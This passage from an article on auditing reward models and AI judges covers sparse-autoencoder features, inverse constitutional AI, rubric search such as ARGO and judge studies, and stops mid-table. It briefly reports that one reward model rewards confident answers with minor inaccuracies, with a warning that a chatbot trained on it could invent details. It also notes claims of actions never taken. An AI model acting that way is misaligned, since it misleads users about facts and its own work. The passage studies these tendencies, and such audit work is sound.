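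The researchers then trained a sparse autoencoder on these differences. This type of network learns to represent a long list of numbers using a few active features from a larger set, so that it can rebuild the original list from them. They used 32 features for each dataset, with about four active for a typical pair. A feature's value is positive if the first answer has more of some quality, negative if the second does, and zero if the feature is inactive. Larger sets of features mostly produced duplicates and hardly improved predictions.

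A language model then described each feature. The table gives paraphrases of some of these descriptions, with the estimated change in how often people prefer an answer that has the quality described. The estimates account for differences in length, since people often favour longer answers.

| Dataset | Description | Share of pairs where active | Change in win rate (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LMArena, a public site for comparing chatbots | Refuses the request | 16% | −31 |
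| LMArena | Uses headings, lists and bold type | 45% | +19 |
| HH-RLHF, an early set of ratings for helpfulness and harmlessness | Expresses uncertainty or deflects | 23% | −14 |
| Community Alignment, a set built around differing values | Emphasizes sustainability | 13% | −34 |
| Reddit | Uses slang or informal language | 10% | +7 |

Some of these descriptions can be used immediately to correct training data. In the LMArena pairs with the strongest refusal feature, one answer correctly declined a toxic request and users voted for the other. Movva and colleagues reversed the labels on the 1,000 strongest examples and trained a reward model on the corrected data. Its accuracy on a safety test, where guessing scores 25 percent, rose from 8.9 to 46.2 percent, and its other abilities did not get worse.

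### Where the accuracy goes

The mean AUC of 0.672 given earlier comes from a regression on these 32 features. On average, that regression kept 67 percent of a black-box reward model's gain over guessing. Most of the loss occurs before the sparse autoencoder is applied, since a regression on all 1,536 numbers kept only 77 percent of that gain. Reducing those numbers to 32 features lost about another ten percentage points. An auditor who wanted more accurate rules might therefore do better to start from a richer representation of the answers than to allow more features. The reward model probably does better than the regression because its training adjusted how it processes the text itself, and because it can combine signals in ways that a weighted sum can't.

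The results behind the averages also vary widely between datasets. The features kept 93 percent of the reward model's gain on LMArena and 77 percent on PRISM, which contains many conversations about contentious topics, but only 30 percent on HH-RLHF. A short list of qualities can therefore explain much more of what a reward model has learned about one group's choices than about another's.

All of these percentages describe accuracy. Agreement with the reward model itself could be far lower, as the mug shots illustrate.

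These results also differ from rules that someone could check, because the regression uses each feature's exact value from the sparse autoencoder. A person who has only the description "refuses the request" has to judge from the text whether it applies and how strongly.

### Testing a description

Movva and colleagues test each description by how well it predicts the feature. A language model sees five pairs in which the feature is strong and writes a short description of what distinguishes the answers. It does this five times with different examples. A second language model then reads 300 other pairs with only the description to go on. It marks each pair +1 if the description fits the first answer better, −1 if it fits the second better, and 0 if it fits neither. The score of a description is

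score = correlation between these marks and the feature's values

The researchers keep the best of the five descriptions if its correlation with the feature is too high to be a coincidence. With 300 pairs and a correction for testing 32 features, a correlation of about 0.18 is enough. A description at that minimum would account for only about 3 percent of the variation in the feature. Many descriptions presumably do much better, but passing the test shows only that a description is related to its feature. On LMArena, 22 of the 32 features had a description that passed. The regression apparently uses all 32, so some of its accuracy there may come from features without an accepted description.

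The task is also easier because the feature is active in all 300 test pairs. The refusal feature is inactive in 84 percent of LMArena pairs, and the test doesn't show how often its description would seem to apply to those. A grader using the description as a criterion would have to judge them too.

*C²R* (2026), a paper on improving sparse autoencoders, uses a test with human readers. They look at texts in which a feature is active, summarize the pattern in one sentence, and then judge whether the feature should be active in each of 15 new texts. This is closer to how someone would apply a criterion, but yes-or-no answers don't test whether readers can tell a strong case from a weak one, which matters if the rule gives the feature a weight.

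Movva and colleagues made two further checks. In one of the datasets, some annotators had explained their choices in writing. For about 60 percent of 5,000 choices, a language model judged that the annotator's reason matched at least one of the active features. It found a match for about a third of the choices when given random inactive features instead, so roughly half of the apparent matches could be loose resemblances. In the other check, three outside researchers rated 47 features that predicted preferences. By the median rating, all 47 descriptions were clear and 41 were helpful. The raters said whether they could easily recognize each quality in an answer, but were not tested on this.

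A more demanding test is to plant a pattern and see whether the method finds it. *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation* (Movva, Peng and colleagues, 2025), which introduced an earlier version of the method, ran this test on synthetic data. At recovering the planted explanations, that version scored at least 0.06 higher than the alternatives tested on F1, a measure that runs from 0 to 1 and penalizes both missed and false findings.

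### What a short name leaves out

A correct description can still make a bad rule. In the Community Alignment data, people strongly disliked answers that emphasized sustainability. The examples suggest this was because the answers changed the subject. When someone asked what to wear to a formal event, for instance, one answer recommended renting clothes to protect the environment. Hostility to environmentalism is an unlikely reason, since three-quarters of the annotators placed themselves at the political centre or on the left.

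A scorecard that subtracted points for "emphasizes sustainability" would predict these choices well, but it would also mark down a good answer to a question about recycling. The feature's description leaves out the condition that the topic is irrelevant to the prompt, because the feature only compares the two answers. Movva and colleagues warn that a reward model trained on such data could make the same mistake.

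A feature's name can also fail to explain why the feature matters. *SparseRM* (2025) builds a small reward model from the internal features of an open language model. For a preference for truthful answers, it lists the ten most prominent features with their names from a public database. Only four relate directly to whether a statement is correct. The list includes "WRONG, untrue remarks", which makes sense, but also "Concluding or summarizing statements". An auditor could check whether an answer ends with a summary, but would still not know why a summary should suggest that the answer is true or false.

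Other names are too broad to check. *Interpretable Reward Model via Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) describes a reward model with so many features that the researchers had a language model name them. One name covers ethical considerations, including privacy, respect and responsible communication. Two graders could easily disagree about whether an answer fits that name, even if the feature is consistent.

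### Replacing exact values with descriptions

The cost of relying on descriptions depends on how closely a score based on them follows the score based on exact values. Let r be the correlation between the two. If both scores roughly follow bell curves, and the errors in applying the descriptions have nothing to do with what people prefer, then

AUC with descriptions ≈ Φ( r × Φ⁻¹(AUC with exact values) )

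where Φ is again the cumulative normal distribution. Starting from the 0.672 that Movva and colleagues report, a correlation of 0.8 would lower the AUC to about 0.64, and a correlation of 0.6 would lower it to about 0.61. Measured by the mean AUCs, the share of the reward model's gain would fall from 65 percent to 52 or 40 percent. These are illustrations, since the reported AUC is for exact values only. They suggest that the wording could cost more than the reduction from 1,536 numbers to 32 features, which took away about ten points.

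Researchers have measured this kind of loss directly inside language models, and it was severe. In *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*, Paulo and Belrose (2025) replaced one component of a language model with a wider network in which few units are active at a time. A language model wrote a description of each unit, and another used that description and the surrounding text to predict how active the unit should be. Replacing the real values with these predictions increased the original model's errors in predicting text about as much as setting the component's output to zero.

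EleutherAI, a research group that ran related experiments, identifies two sources of damage: the sparse autoencoder itself and the written descriptions of its features. The group cites a test in which inserting an autoencoder with 16 million features into GPT-4 did as much harm as training the model with 90 percent less computing power. In the group's preliminary experiments, calculating the features from their descriptions almost completely destroyed a model's performance.

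Rare features may be part of the difficulty. Suppose a feature is active at one word in 1,000, and a reader of its description wrongly marks one word in 100. The false marks then outnumber the correct ones by about ten to one, even though the reader classifies about 99 percent of words correctly. A language model also needs many features at once, with accurate values at every word.

Rules for comparing answers are less demanding. They use a few dozen features, most of which are active in at least a tenth of all pairs, and it is often enough to know which answer has more of a quality. Language models have also become better at reading since these experiments. The loss for preference rules is therefore probably much smaller than the loss inside a language model, but neither result gives its size.

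In *Position* (2026), Peng, Movva and colleagues suggest a way around the problem. They argue that sparse autoencoders are good at discovering concepts nobody had thought to look for, even if they are less effective for acting on known concepts. On this view, people can use a feature to find a criterion, then measure the named quality afresh and choose a new weight for it, without trying to reproduce the feature's values.

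The mug-shot study worked this way. After the morphs had suggested grooming and heavy faces, people rated real photographs for both. The ratings of heavy faces helped to predict judges' decisions even after the researchers had accounted for the network's own prediction. Putting the pattern into words and measuring it separately had therefore added information about judges that the network's prediction did not capture. That information makes the criterion better for predicting judges, but to that extent the criterion no longer describes the network.

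## Writing a rubric that imitates a model's preferences

Movva and colleagues found numerical features first and described them afterwards. A language model can also write criteria directly, by reading pairs of answers and suggesting why one of them won. A program then looks for the criteria with which an LLM judge repeats the most choices:

best rubric = the rubric R, within a length limit, that maximizes agreement(judge using R, target choices)

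The target choices may come from people or from a trained model. Either way, the judge favours some answers over others before it reads any rubric, because its own training has already taught it much of what people like. Most of a high agreement can therefore come from the judge. To find out what the rubric adds, one also has to run the judge without it:

rubric's contribution = agreement with the rubric − agreement without it

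### Proposing and filtering principles

Findeis, Hüllermeier and colleagues (2024), in *Inverse Constitutional AI*, introduced this kind of search to explain datasets of people's choices. In constitutional AI, developers write a list of principles, called a constitution, and a language model uses it to judge answers. The inverse method starts from the judgments and works back to the principles:

1. A language model reads one pair at a time, with the preferred answer marked, and suggests short rules that could explain the choice. A second prompt asks for rules that select bad answers, because a single prompt seldom produced both kinds.
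2. A program converts the rules to embeddings, which are lists of numbers that represent their meaning, and groups similar ones.
3. It keeps one rule at random from each group.
4. A language model applies each remaining rule to the training pairs. For each pair it votes for one of the answers or marks the rule as irrelevant.
5. The program drops rules that are relevant to fewer than 10 percent of pairs, ranks the rest by correct votes minus wrong votes, and keeps the top few, usually five.

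The ranking favours broad rules over accurate ones. The researchers tested some suspicious rules on 5,115 choices from Chatbot Arena, later renamed LMArena. A rule that selects the "overly lengthy" answer was relevant to 97.1 percent of pairs and correct on 57.1 percent of those, so its correct votes outnumbered its wrong ones by 0.971 × (0.571 − 0.429), or 13.8 percent of all pairs. A rule that selects numbered lists was correct more often, at 62.3 percent, but relevant to only 45.5 percent of pairs, so its margin was 11.2 percent.

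Hardly anyone deliberately chooses an answer because it is too long. Findeis and colleagues stress that their principles only correlate with the choices, and that very different constitutions may fit the same data equally well. A rule that favours overlong answers is still a useful warning, since a reward model trained on the same choices could learn to favour length too.

### Choices that go against the judge

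Findeis and colleagues tested the method on AlpacaEval, a set of 648 pairs, each labelled by four people. Without principles, GPT-4o matched the majority choice on 72.6 percent of test pairs. With five principles, it matched only 68.5 percent. The researchers suggest that GPT-4o concentrated on the short list and neglected finer distinctions it would otherwise have made.

The judge already agreed with people so often that this test could show little of what principles add. The researchers therefore flipped every label, so that the answer people had rejected became the preferred one, and wrote new principles for the flipped data. The table shows the percentage of flipped labels that each judge matched on unseen pairs, averaged over six runs.

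| Judge | Test pairs | Without principles | With five principles |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 65 | 26.9 | 66.4 |
| GPT-4o | 324 | 33.8 | 61.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 65 | 35.9 | 39.5 |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | 324 | 45.8 | 54.2 |

The principles raised GPT-4o's agreement by 28 to 40 points, so a capable judge can follow written rules that contradict its usual verdicts. GPT-3.5 Turbo gained much less, although on the smaller test it used the principles GPT-4o had written.

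The large gain is weaker evidence than it seems that five principles describe the choices well, because reversing every verdict of the unaided GPT-4o matched 72.3 percent of the flipped labels on the smaller test, more than the principles did. The principles could therefore have worked mainly by telling the judge to prefer the worse answer. One of the best lists included rules favoring "incorrect or nonsensical logic" and less engaging language. Findeis and colleagues suggest that a few rules like these may lead the judge to adopt an "opposite persona" and choose against its usual preferences even on pairs that no rule covers. When they left near-duplicate rules in the list, agreement rose to 70.0 percent, which fits that explanation.

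A smaller experiment avoids this problem. The researchers made 30 pairs from three arbitrary rules, such as preferring cats to dogs and lemon ice cream to raspberry. GPT-3.5 Turbo matched 37.8 percent of the choices unaided and 86.7 percent when given principles derived from these pairs. Reversing its unaided answers would have matched only 62 percent, so the principles must have contained specific information. But the researchers tested the principles on the same 30 pairs, and real preferences are seldom this simple.

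The method reproduces ordinary human choices much less well. In *Open Problems in Constitutional Preference Reconstruction*, Clifford, Amir and colleagues (2026) repeated it with six language models on three datasets. Judges given principles matched an average of 64.5 percent of unseen choices, compared with 50 percent for guessing. Agreement corrected for guessing is therefore 0.29, though people's choices are too inconsistent for any method to come close to 1.

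Clifford and colleagues also tried to improve the principles by discarding weak ones early and showing the language model where middling ones succeeded and failed, so it could reword them. The new principles applied to more pairs and were somewhat more accurate individually, but together they raised agreement only to 65.5 percent, a change well within the margin of error. A principle adds little to the list if it is right about the same pairs as the others. They also found that lists with quite different content could reproduce the choices equally well, so an auditor shouldn't assume that any one list gives the reasons behind the data.

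### Keeping a diverse core

Xie, Huang and colleagues (2025) designed the method in *From Implicit Weights to Explicit Rubrics* to avoid such overlap. A language model first writes criteria for a single preference pair, and a judge then uses them to choose between the two answers. If the judge picks the wrong one, the language model revises the criteria, up to ten times. On HelpSteer3, a dataset of human choices, the share of pairs the judge got right rose from 86.1 to 95.8 percent over these revisions.

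Criteria from many pairs repeat one another, so a program selects a diverse core. It converts each criterion into an embedding and adds criteria one at a time, always taking the one that most increases the coding rate:

coding rate = ½ × log det( I + EᵀE / (ε² × n) )

Here n is the number of criteria, E holds their embeddings as columns, and EᵀE is a table of the similarity between each pair of criteria. I is a table with ones on the diagonal and zeros elsewhere, and det is the determinant, which grows when the embeddings point in different directions. The constant ε sets how finely the formula distinguishes embeddings, and the researchers use 0.5.

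Suppose every embedding has length 1. A single criterion then has a coding rate of ½ × log 5, or 0.80. Adding an exact copy leaves the rate at 0.80, while adding an unrelated criterion raises it to 1.10. Adding a third criterion that duplicates one of those two lowers the rate to 1.07, because the formula divides by the number of criteria. The program uses this penalty to determine when to stop.

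Xie and colleagues processed the pairs in batches of ten. The gain turned negative in the sixth batch, and the program stopped after the seventh, having used 70 pairs and kept about 60 criteria. A final step sorted these under five headings: factual accuracy, compliance with the request, clarity, coverage, and faithfulness to the context.

The researchers take the early stop as evidence that a compact set of criteria governs human preferences, but the stop is partly a result of the formula. For n criteria with nothing in common, the coding rate is (n/2) × log(1 + 4/n), which is 1.68 for ten criteria, 1.94 for sixty, and always below 2. After a few dozen criteria, another one adds little, however original it is. A negative gain does show that new criteria overlapped with old ones. But the coding rate compares only their wording, so it can't show whether the core would reproduce the choices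 in the remaining data.

### What the 70 pairs added

The researchers tested the rubric on several benchmarks, including the one that *RewardBench 2* (2025) introduced. For most of that benchmark's prompts, a judge picks the one correct answer out of four, so guessing scores 25 percent. The judge in the first four rows of the table is Qwen3-8B, a fairly small open model.

| Judge or reward model | Accuracy on RewardBench 2 (%) |
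|---|---|
| Judge without a rubric | 74.37 |
| Judge with a prompt that people wrote for another benchmark | 78.93 |
| Judge with principles from Inverse Constitutional AI | 79.73 |
| Judge with the rubric from 70 pairs | 80.91 |
| Reward model built on Qwen3-8B | 78.20 |
| Best trained reward model in the comparison | 86.50 |

The reward model built on Qwen3-8B was trained on 26 million preference pairs. Xie and colleagues conclude that their rubric needs about 370,000 times less data and that "alignment signals are highly compressible".

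That comparison leaves out how well the judge did without the rubric. The judge scored 55.9 points above guessing with the rubric and 49.4 points above guessing without it, so the rubric supplied about 12 percent of the improvement over guessing. The rubric also helped a weak judge little, raising Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy only from 43.8 to 45.4 percent. If the rubric contained most of what a judge needs, it should have made that model a good judge.

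The 6.54-point gain also did not depend entirely on the 70 pairs. The hand-written prompt gained 4.56 points without using any, but it was less dependable. On the first version of RewardBench, it lowered the judge's accuracy from 92.9 to 85.6 percent, while the learned rubric raised it to 93.5. With a larger judge, Qwen3-32B, the researchers also replaced the coding-rate selection with a random choice from the pool of criteria. Accuracy was 75.6 percent with no rubric, 79.1 with the random criteria and 82.3 with the selected ones, so the random criteria achieved about half of the gain.

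The smaller judge's 2.7-point lead over the reward model built on Qwen3-8B is also doubtful. RewardBench 2 defines its overall score as the plain average of six category scores. Xie and colleagues report an overall score of 82.27 percent for the larger judge, but the six category scores they publish average 79.4. They seem to have weighted every case equally instead. If they did the same for the smaller judge, and the reward model's 78.20 follows the official definition, the lead might disappear.

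The choice of average also affects how much of the larger judge's gain is attributed to each category. The biggest rise was in "Ties", where a prompt has several correct answers and the judge should place all of them above the wrong ones. Accuracy there went from 56.9 to 82.4 percent. Ties has only 102 of the 1,865 cases, going by the counts in *Beyond Rubrics* (2026). It accounts for about a fifth of the gain if all cases count equally, but half under the official average. The scores for mathematics and for staying on topic hardly changed.

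So 60 criteria were enough to improve a judge that already agreed with most of the labels. The experiment does not show that they could replace the millions of examples the judge was trained on, and the best reward model was still 5.6 points more accurate. If the preferences were unusual, such as those of one profession or one bank, the judge would agree with fewer of the labels, and the rubric might need to be much longer.

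Judges can respond to a rubric's content even when the rubric adds little to their accuracy. Kawabata and Sugawara (2026), in *C2*, had models write a separate rubric for each of 300 difficult pairs. Their Qwen3-8B judge was right on 61.0 percent of pairs without a rubric and 62.4 percent with a randomly chosen one. Accuracy rose to 74.7 percent with rubrics that GPT-5 had rated highly and fell to 49.3 percent with those it had rated poorly, so a bad rubric can be worse than none. GPT-5 rated the rubrics partly by how well they separated the correct answer from the wrong one, so this method can't be used to select rubrics for new pairs whose correct answer isn't known.

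### Matching a reward model's probabilities

Both of these search methods imitate people's choices. OpenAI's ARGO, short for Automated Rubric Grader Optimization, imitates a reward model. Sodhi, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Black Box Reward Models*, describe a search for the rubric that brings a judge's probabilities closest to the reward model's. For a pair of answers, let p be the reward model's probability that the first is better, and q the judge's probability when it uses the rubric. ARGO minimizes the average of

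mismatch = p × log(p / q) + (1 − p) × log((1 − p) / (1 − q))

This quantity, the Kullback–Leibler divergence, is zero when p and q are equal. It differs from a count of matching verdicts because it depends on the probabilities themselves. The mismatch is 0.23 when p is 0.90 and q is 0.60, even though both models rank the same answer higher. It is only 0.02 when p is 0.55 and q is 0.45, although the models then rank different answers higher. The search therefore gives the most weight to pairs where the reward model is confident.

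A language model learns to write the rubrics by reinforcement learning, which makes outputs that earn a high score more likely. Each round has four steps:

1. The language model writes several candidate rubrics, with criteria, descriptions and usually a scoring scheme.
2. A judge applies each rubric to a set of answer pairs, and the rubric's score is how closely the judge's preferences match the reward model's.
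3. The program adjusts the language model so that it becomes more likely to write rubrics like the high-scoring ones.
4. It reviews the latest attempts and rewrites the prompt for the next round to reflect what worked.

Sodhi and colleagues applied ARGO to two reward models, one that had learned from a general population similar to ChatGPT's users and one that had learned from experts who knew OpenAI's policies better. In the post's main charts, accuracy is the share of unseen pairs on which the judge and the reward model prefer the same answer. This measures fidelity to the reward model, and it rose during training for both populations.

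The only final figures stated in the text come from an appendix about the general users. Rubrics trained on the reward model's verdicts reached about 76 percent, and rubrics trained on the users' original choices about 64 percent. The appendix doesn't make clear what the judge had to agree with in either case:

- If both figures measure agreement with the reward model, as in the main charts, the comparison favours the first group of rubrics, since only those had trained for that target.
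- If both measure agreement with people, 76 percent is remarkably high compared with the 65 percent or so that Clifford and colleagues obtained on other datasets.
- If each measures agreement with the labels used in training, the gap shows only that the reward model's verdicts are easier to imitate than people's choices.

OpenAI attributes this to the reward model smoothing over noise in the choices, much as a neural network can smooth noisy medical diagnoses. That is plausible on any of these readings. If the 76 percent figure measures fidelity to the reward model, the judge still contradicts the model on about one pair in four. The post also doesn't report how often the judge without a rubric agrees with the reward model, so we can't tell how much ARGO contributes.

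### What the rubrics exposed

Even an imperfect copy can reveal preferences that a developer would want to know about. The rubric for the general users' reward model ranks relevance and concrete results, such as code or lists, above accuracy, and describes concrete results as "highly valued even if minor inaccuracies". It also favors a confident tone and accepting the user's assumptions, and penalizes refusing to guess. Sodhi and colleagues warn that a chatbot trained with this reward model could learn to deliver exactly what someone asked for while making up some of the details.

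The rubric for the experts' reward model is stricter. It ranks accuracy second, after giving only the answer requested, and penalizes answers that claim the chatbot did something it didn't, such as sending an email. The two groups had seen different prompts and answers, so these differences don't come only from what each group values.

Another experiment concerned a reward model for web pages. The rubric gave most weight to content, layout and typography, and less to whether the page worked. In the post's example, the reward model scores the better-looking of two pages higher even though its buttons are broken. The model was trained on the choices of people who compared pages for their looks, so this isn't very surprising, but it matters if a developer uses the score as a general measure of quality.

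These criteria are best treated as leads, because ARGO keeps whatever wording brings the judge closer to the reward model overall. A line may therefore survive because the lines around it work well. An auditor could test the line about inaccuracies directly by adding a small error to a concrete answer and comparing the reward model's score for that answer with its score for a vague but correct one. Sodhi and colleagues add that nobody yet knows whether deleting an unwanted line from a rubric and training a chatbot with the edited version would remove the corresponding behaviour.

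The rubrics also changed form during training. Early rubrics for the experts' reward model had many gates, which are rules that cap the score, such as a maximum of 3 overall for an answer with invented references. Rubrics from the middle of training gave each category a percentage, such as 30 for fulfilling the task, 20 for accuracy and 5 for safety, and adjusted these for creative or sensitive requests. By the last 400 of about 1,000 training steps, most gates and percentages were gone, and the judge decided how to combine the criteria.

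Agreement rose in two sharp jumps, which roughly separate these stages. Sodhi and colleagues think the gates were brittle and easy for the judge to misapply. The criteria changed at the same time, so the post doesn't establish how much of the improvement came from dropping the gates. The later rubrics have higher fidelity but are harder for an auditor to use. With percentages, a person can work out how far a factual error should lower the total, but the later rubrics leave that decision to the judge.

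### Closer scores without better predictions

A rubric can also make one language model imitate another. Pawelek did this in *Distillation by Prompt*, an August 2026 study, for a lender that screens bank statements for small loans. Claude Sonnet 4.6, a cloud model, scored each applicant from 0 to 10 using a written rubric. The lender wanted a model that could run on its own computers so that bank records could stay there. Gemma 3 27B could, but it gave noticeably higher scores with the same rubric.

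Pawelek looked at applications where the two scores differed by more than two points and noted which warning signs Claude had mentioned and Gemma had not. A five-item checklist for Gemma's rubric was based on these signs. One item caps the score at 3 if the applicant has borrowed from five or more lenders at once.

The study then compared the scores for 140 applications with the final decisions. In 37 cases an underwriter had approved the loan and the applicant had taken it.

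| Model | Same score as Claude | Within 2 points of Claude | Average difference from Claude | AUC for the final decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma, original rubric | 25% | 74% | +1.36 | 0.743 |
| Gemma, with checklist | 50% | 91% | −0.34 | 0.708 |
| Claude | – | – | – | 0.742 |

The checklist doubled Gemma's exact agreement with Claude but did not make Gemma better at predicting the decisions. The drop in AUC could easily be chance, since the 95 percent interval for the change runs from −0.102 to +0.033. Without the checklist, Gemma already ranked applicants as well as Claude did. It mostly scored them 7 or 8 where Claude gave 2 or 3, but AUC measures only the order of the scores, and Gemma's order was about as useful as Claude's.

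The better match is still useful, because the lender can switch models without resetting the cut-offs it had tuned to Claude's scores. But agreement alone would have suggested that Gemma had learned to assess applicants better. The final decisions are an imperfect standard too. Underwriters saw credit scores and employment checks that the models did not, some applicants dropped out for their own reasons, and nobody knows whether rejected applicants would have repaid.

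Comparing the two models also failed to reveal a mistake in their shared rubric. The rubric said not to penalize bounced payments or negative balances, because past loans showed that each of these alone hardly predicted whether a loan would be profitable. But it stated this as a general rule, so a model that followed it would dismiss these signs even when several appeared together. Claude Sonnet 4.6 had been ignoring the rule all along, while two newer models followed it and seldom gave the rubric's most severe warning. When Pawelek limited the rule to signs that appeared alone, these warnings rose from 10 to 26 for one of the newer models and from 17 to 27 for the other. The lender had missed the mistake for months while comparing models only with one another, and Pawelek found the mistake by comparing them with the underwriters' decisions.

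## What the executor adds when it applies the rules

Running a judge without its rubric showed that the rubric of Xie and colleagues supplied only about 12 percent of the judge's improvement over guessing. Keeping the rubric fixed and changing the judge also shows what the executor contributes. If two competent judges apply the same criteria to the same answer and reach different verdicts, the written criteria did not determine the verdict.

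In *From Rubrics to Reliable Scores*, Hong, Yao and colleagues (2026) gave four language models the same rubric for scoring student essays and compared the scores with those of human graders. They measured agreement with quadratic weighted kappa, a version of Cohen's kappa that counts large differences between scores more heavily than small ones. Agreement ranged from 0.20 for the smallest model to 0.48 for the best. Lack of skill explains some of that spread, but GPT-4o agreed slightly less with the human graders than the smaller GPT-4o mini did.

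Several judges may give the same verdict because they share a habit that the rubric does not contain. To rule this out, one can work out which verdicts the rubric alone determines.

### When a rubric settles the winner

*When Rubrics Do Not Decide* (Pan, Xia and colleagues, 2026) illustrates the problem with two answers to the question of how to get to campus. Answer A compares the cost and speed of walking and taking the bus. Answer B makes a single short recommendation. The rubric has four criteria, and the last two columns show two weightings it permits.

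| Criterion | A | B | First weighting | Second weighting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names two travel options | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Mentions the cost | pass | fail | 0.35 | 0.15 |
| Selects one option | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |
| Uses at most 12 words | fail | pass | 0.15 | 0.35 |

The first weighting gives A 0.70 and B 0.30, and the second reverses the scores. A judge that picks either answer has added its own choice about whether completeness matters more than brevity.

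To test this in general, let x₁, x₂ and so on be A's score minus B's on each criterion, and let w₁, w₂ and so on be the weights. For any one weighting,

gap = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + wₖxₖ

An evaluator calculates the lowest and highest gap that any permitted weighting can produce. The rubric supports A if the lowest gap is above zero and B if the highest is below zero, because the same answer then wins under every permitted weighting. In the travel example, the gap runs from −0.40 to +0.40, so the rubric supports neither answer.

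If a rubric has no weights but every criterion counts for something, it determines a winner only when one answer is better on at least one criterion and worse on none. Economists call this Pareto dominance. The later rubrics in OpenAI's ARGO dropped their percentages, so they leave many comparisons undecided.

### Judges that decide anyway

Pan and colleagues built a test in which the correct response was purely mechanical. It has 4,200 pairs of answers to simple tasks such as arithmetic and unit conversion, with five pass-or-fail criteria: correctness, completeness, format, concision and the use of a required word. In the cleanest version, judges saw only which answer was better on each criterion, or that the two were equal. Judges were instructed to name a winner only under Pareto dominance, meaning that one answer was better on at least one criterion and worse on none, and to report a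 conflict as undetermined. They were told not to use weights, priorities or majority votes.

Six open models, run without step-by-step reasoning, were right on every pair with a dominant answer or identical results. But on the 1,345 conflicts, they picked a winner 9 to 81 percent of the time, depending on the model.

The researchers then swapped the labels A and B and ran the test again. Many choices changed with the labels, but in 577 cases a model picked the same underlying answer both times. All 577 choices went to the answer that was better on more criteria, even though the instructions had ruled out deciding by majority vote. When each answer was better on the same number of criteria, no model picked the same answer both times. The stable choices therefore fit a count that weights all criteria equally, which the models added themselves, although this doesn't establish how they reached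 their verdicts internally.

Reasoning almost eliminated the problem. With it switched on, three models broke the rule in 2 of 9,720 judgments, which covered every possible combination of results on five criteria, in several formats.

But reasoning can't supply a trade-off that the rubric leaves out. The researchers gave GPT-6.1-sol, a leading OpenAI model, the actual texts of 200 conflicting pairs in both orders. With the explicit rule, it never named a winner. When the instructions did not specify the trade-off, it named a winner in 176 of the 400 judgments, even though its own verdicts on the criteria showed a conflict every time. In 119 of these (29.8 percent of all 400), it did not state the assumption behind its choice. The output format also changed between the two conditions, which may account for some of the difference.

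A verdict without support in the rubric isn't necessarily bad. People often weigh completeness against brevity, and a model may well make the same choice they would. But an auditor won't find the reason for the verdict in the rule.

Developers can reduce the number of open cases by declaring limits on the weights. Pan and colleagues tried this on a dataset in which people had compared two chatbots on four criteria and then named an overall winner. Pareto dominance settled 78.0 percent of 30,425 comparisons. They then required each weight to lie between 0.20 and 0.40. Under these limits, an answer that is better on three criteria and worse on one always wins, because its smallest possible lead is 3 × 0.20 − 0.40 = 0.20. An answer that is better on two, worse on one and equal on the fourth may have no lead, because 2 × 0.20 − 0.40 = 0.

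The limits settled another 2.5 percent of comparisons. When the rater had an overall preference, these new verdicts contradicted it 3.9 percent of the time, compared with 0.9 percent for the verdicts under Pareto dominance. So the declared trade-off mostly matched what people wanted, but it was less reliable than dominance.

### Whose verdicts on the criteria

A judge can follow the combination rule and still decide the outcome by how it assesses the individual criteria. Pan and colleagues took 23 pairs of chatbot answers on which four people agreed that the criteria conflicted. GPT-6.1-sol, which was given the explicit rule, still named a winner in 16 of 45 valid judgments. In all 16 it followed the rule, but it assessed helpfulness, truthfulness or harmlessness differently from the four people, and by its own assessment one answer was dominant.

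An experiment without any language model shows how much these assessments can matter. In MultiPref, a dataset of human preferences, four people compare each pair of answers on the same three criteria and also say which answer is better overall. The researchers applied Pareto dominance to one person's verdicts on the criteria and checked the result against that person's overall choice. They then replaced that person's verdicts with the average of the other three people's, keeping the rule and the overall choice the same. On the 2,707 comparisons that both versions settled, disagreements with the overall choice rose from 16 (0.6 percent) to 780 (28.8 percent). Using one other person's verdicts instead of the average had nearly the same effect.

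Some of that rise reflects people disagreeing about which answer is better. The 0.6 percent may also be too low, since someone who already prefers an answer may score it higher on every criterion. Even so, vague criteria such as "helpful" leave plenty of room for people to judge the same answer differently.

### Splitting one verdict into several

Narrower criteria might leave the executor less to decide. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026), a survey of rubrics, distinguishes three levels of detail. A holistic rubric calls for one overall judgment, an analytic rubric calls for a score on each of several qualities, and an atomic rubric consists of yes-or-no questions. Splitting a verdict into parts makes each one easier to check, but it does not reliably bring the result closer to human judgment.

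Huynh, Shelby and colleagues (2026) compared these formats in *Quantifying the Statistical Effect of Rubric Modifications on Human-Autorater Agreement*, using a dataset of answers to written instructions. Experts had scored each answer from 1 to 5 overall and answered a list of yes-or-no questions about it. Two language models did the same. The table shows Kendall's tau between each model's scores and the experts' scores in the same format. The score for the list is the share of "yes" answers.

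| Format | GPT-4o | Llama 3.1 70B |
|---|---|---|
| One overall score | 0.536 | 0.470 |
| Yes-or-no questions, asked separately | 0.464 | 0.445 |
| Yes-or-no questions, asked all at once | 0.167 | 0.166 |

Asking all the questions at once gave very poor results, because both models then answered "yes" far too often. Asking them separately fixed most of the problem, but one overall score still agreed best with the experts.

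Splitting a judgment into questions changes the result even when experts answer them. The experts' overall scores correlated with their own checklist answers at a tau of only 0.534. Scoring by the share of "yes" answers gives every question equal weight, while the experts evidently considered some questions more important than others. In this dataset, GPT-4o's overall scores matched the experts' overall scores about as well as the experts' checklists did.

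On student essays, GPT-4o's agreement with graders using a whole-essay rubric was 0.44, 0.70 and 0.63 for three writing assignments. When it scored qualities such as organization and word choice separately, its average agreement with people who had scored the same qualities was 0.45, 0.66 and 0.58. Adding context and three example essays raised these averages to 0.54, 0.67 and 0.62. Examples can show a judge where one score ends and the next begins, which a description such as "good word choice" doesn't specify. But they didn't always help, since Llama's agreement fell on several qualities for the first assignment.

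RAND, an American policy research organization, compared five ways of having a language model apply a rubric. Dev, Paskov and colleagues (2026), in *Simpler Is Better for Autograders*, tested:

- giving the model the whole rubric in one prompt
- having a language model rewrite the rubric in more detail first
- checking a list of required items one at a time
- splitting the rubric into weighted sub-criteria
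- using a program that searches for a better prompt

The table compares the whole rubric with the two methods that split it. The numbers are average errors as a fraction of the scoring scale, so lower is better. HarmBench is a set of chatbot responses to harmful requests, and people had marked whether the chatbot complied in each one.

| Model | Essays, whole rubric | Essays, sub-criteria | HarmBench, whole rubric | HarmBench, sub-criteria | Biology, whole rubric | Biology, item by item |
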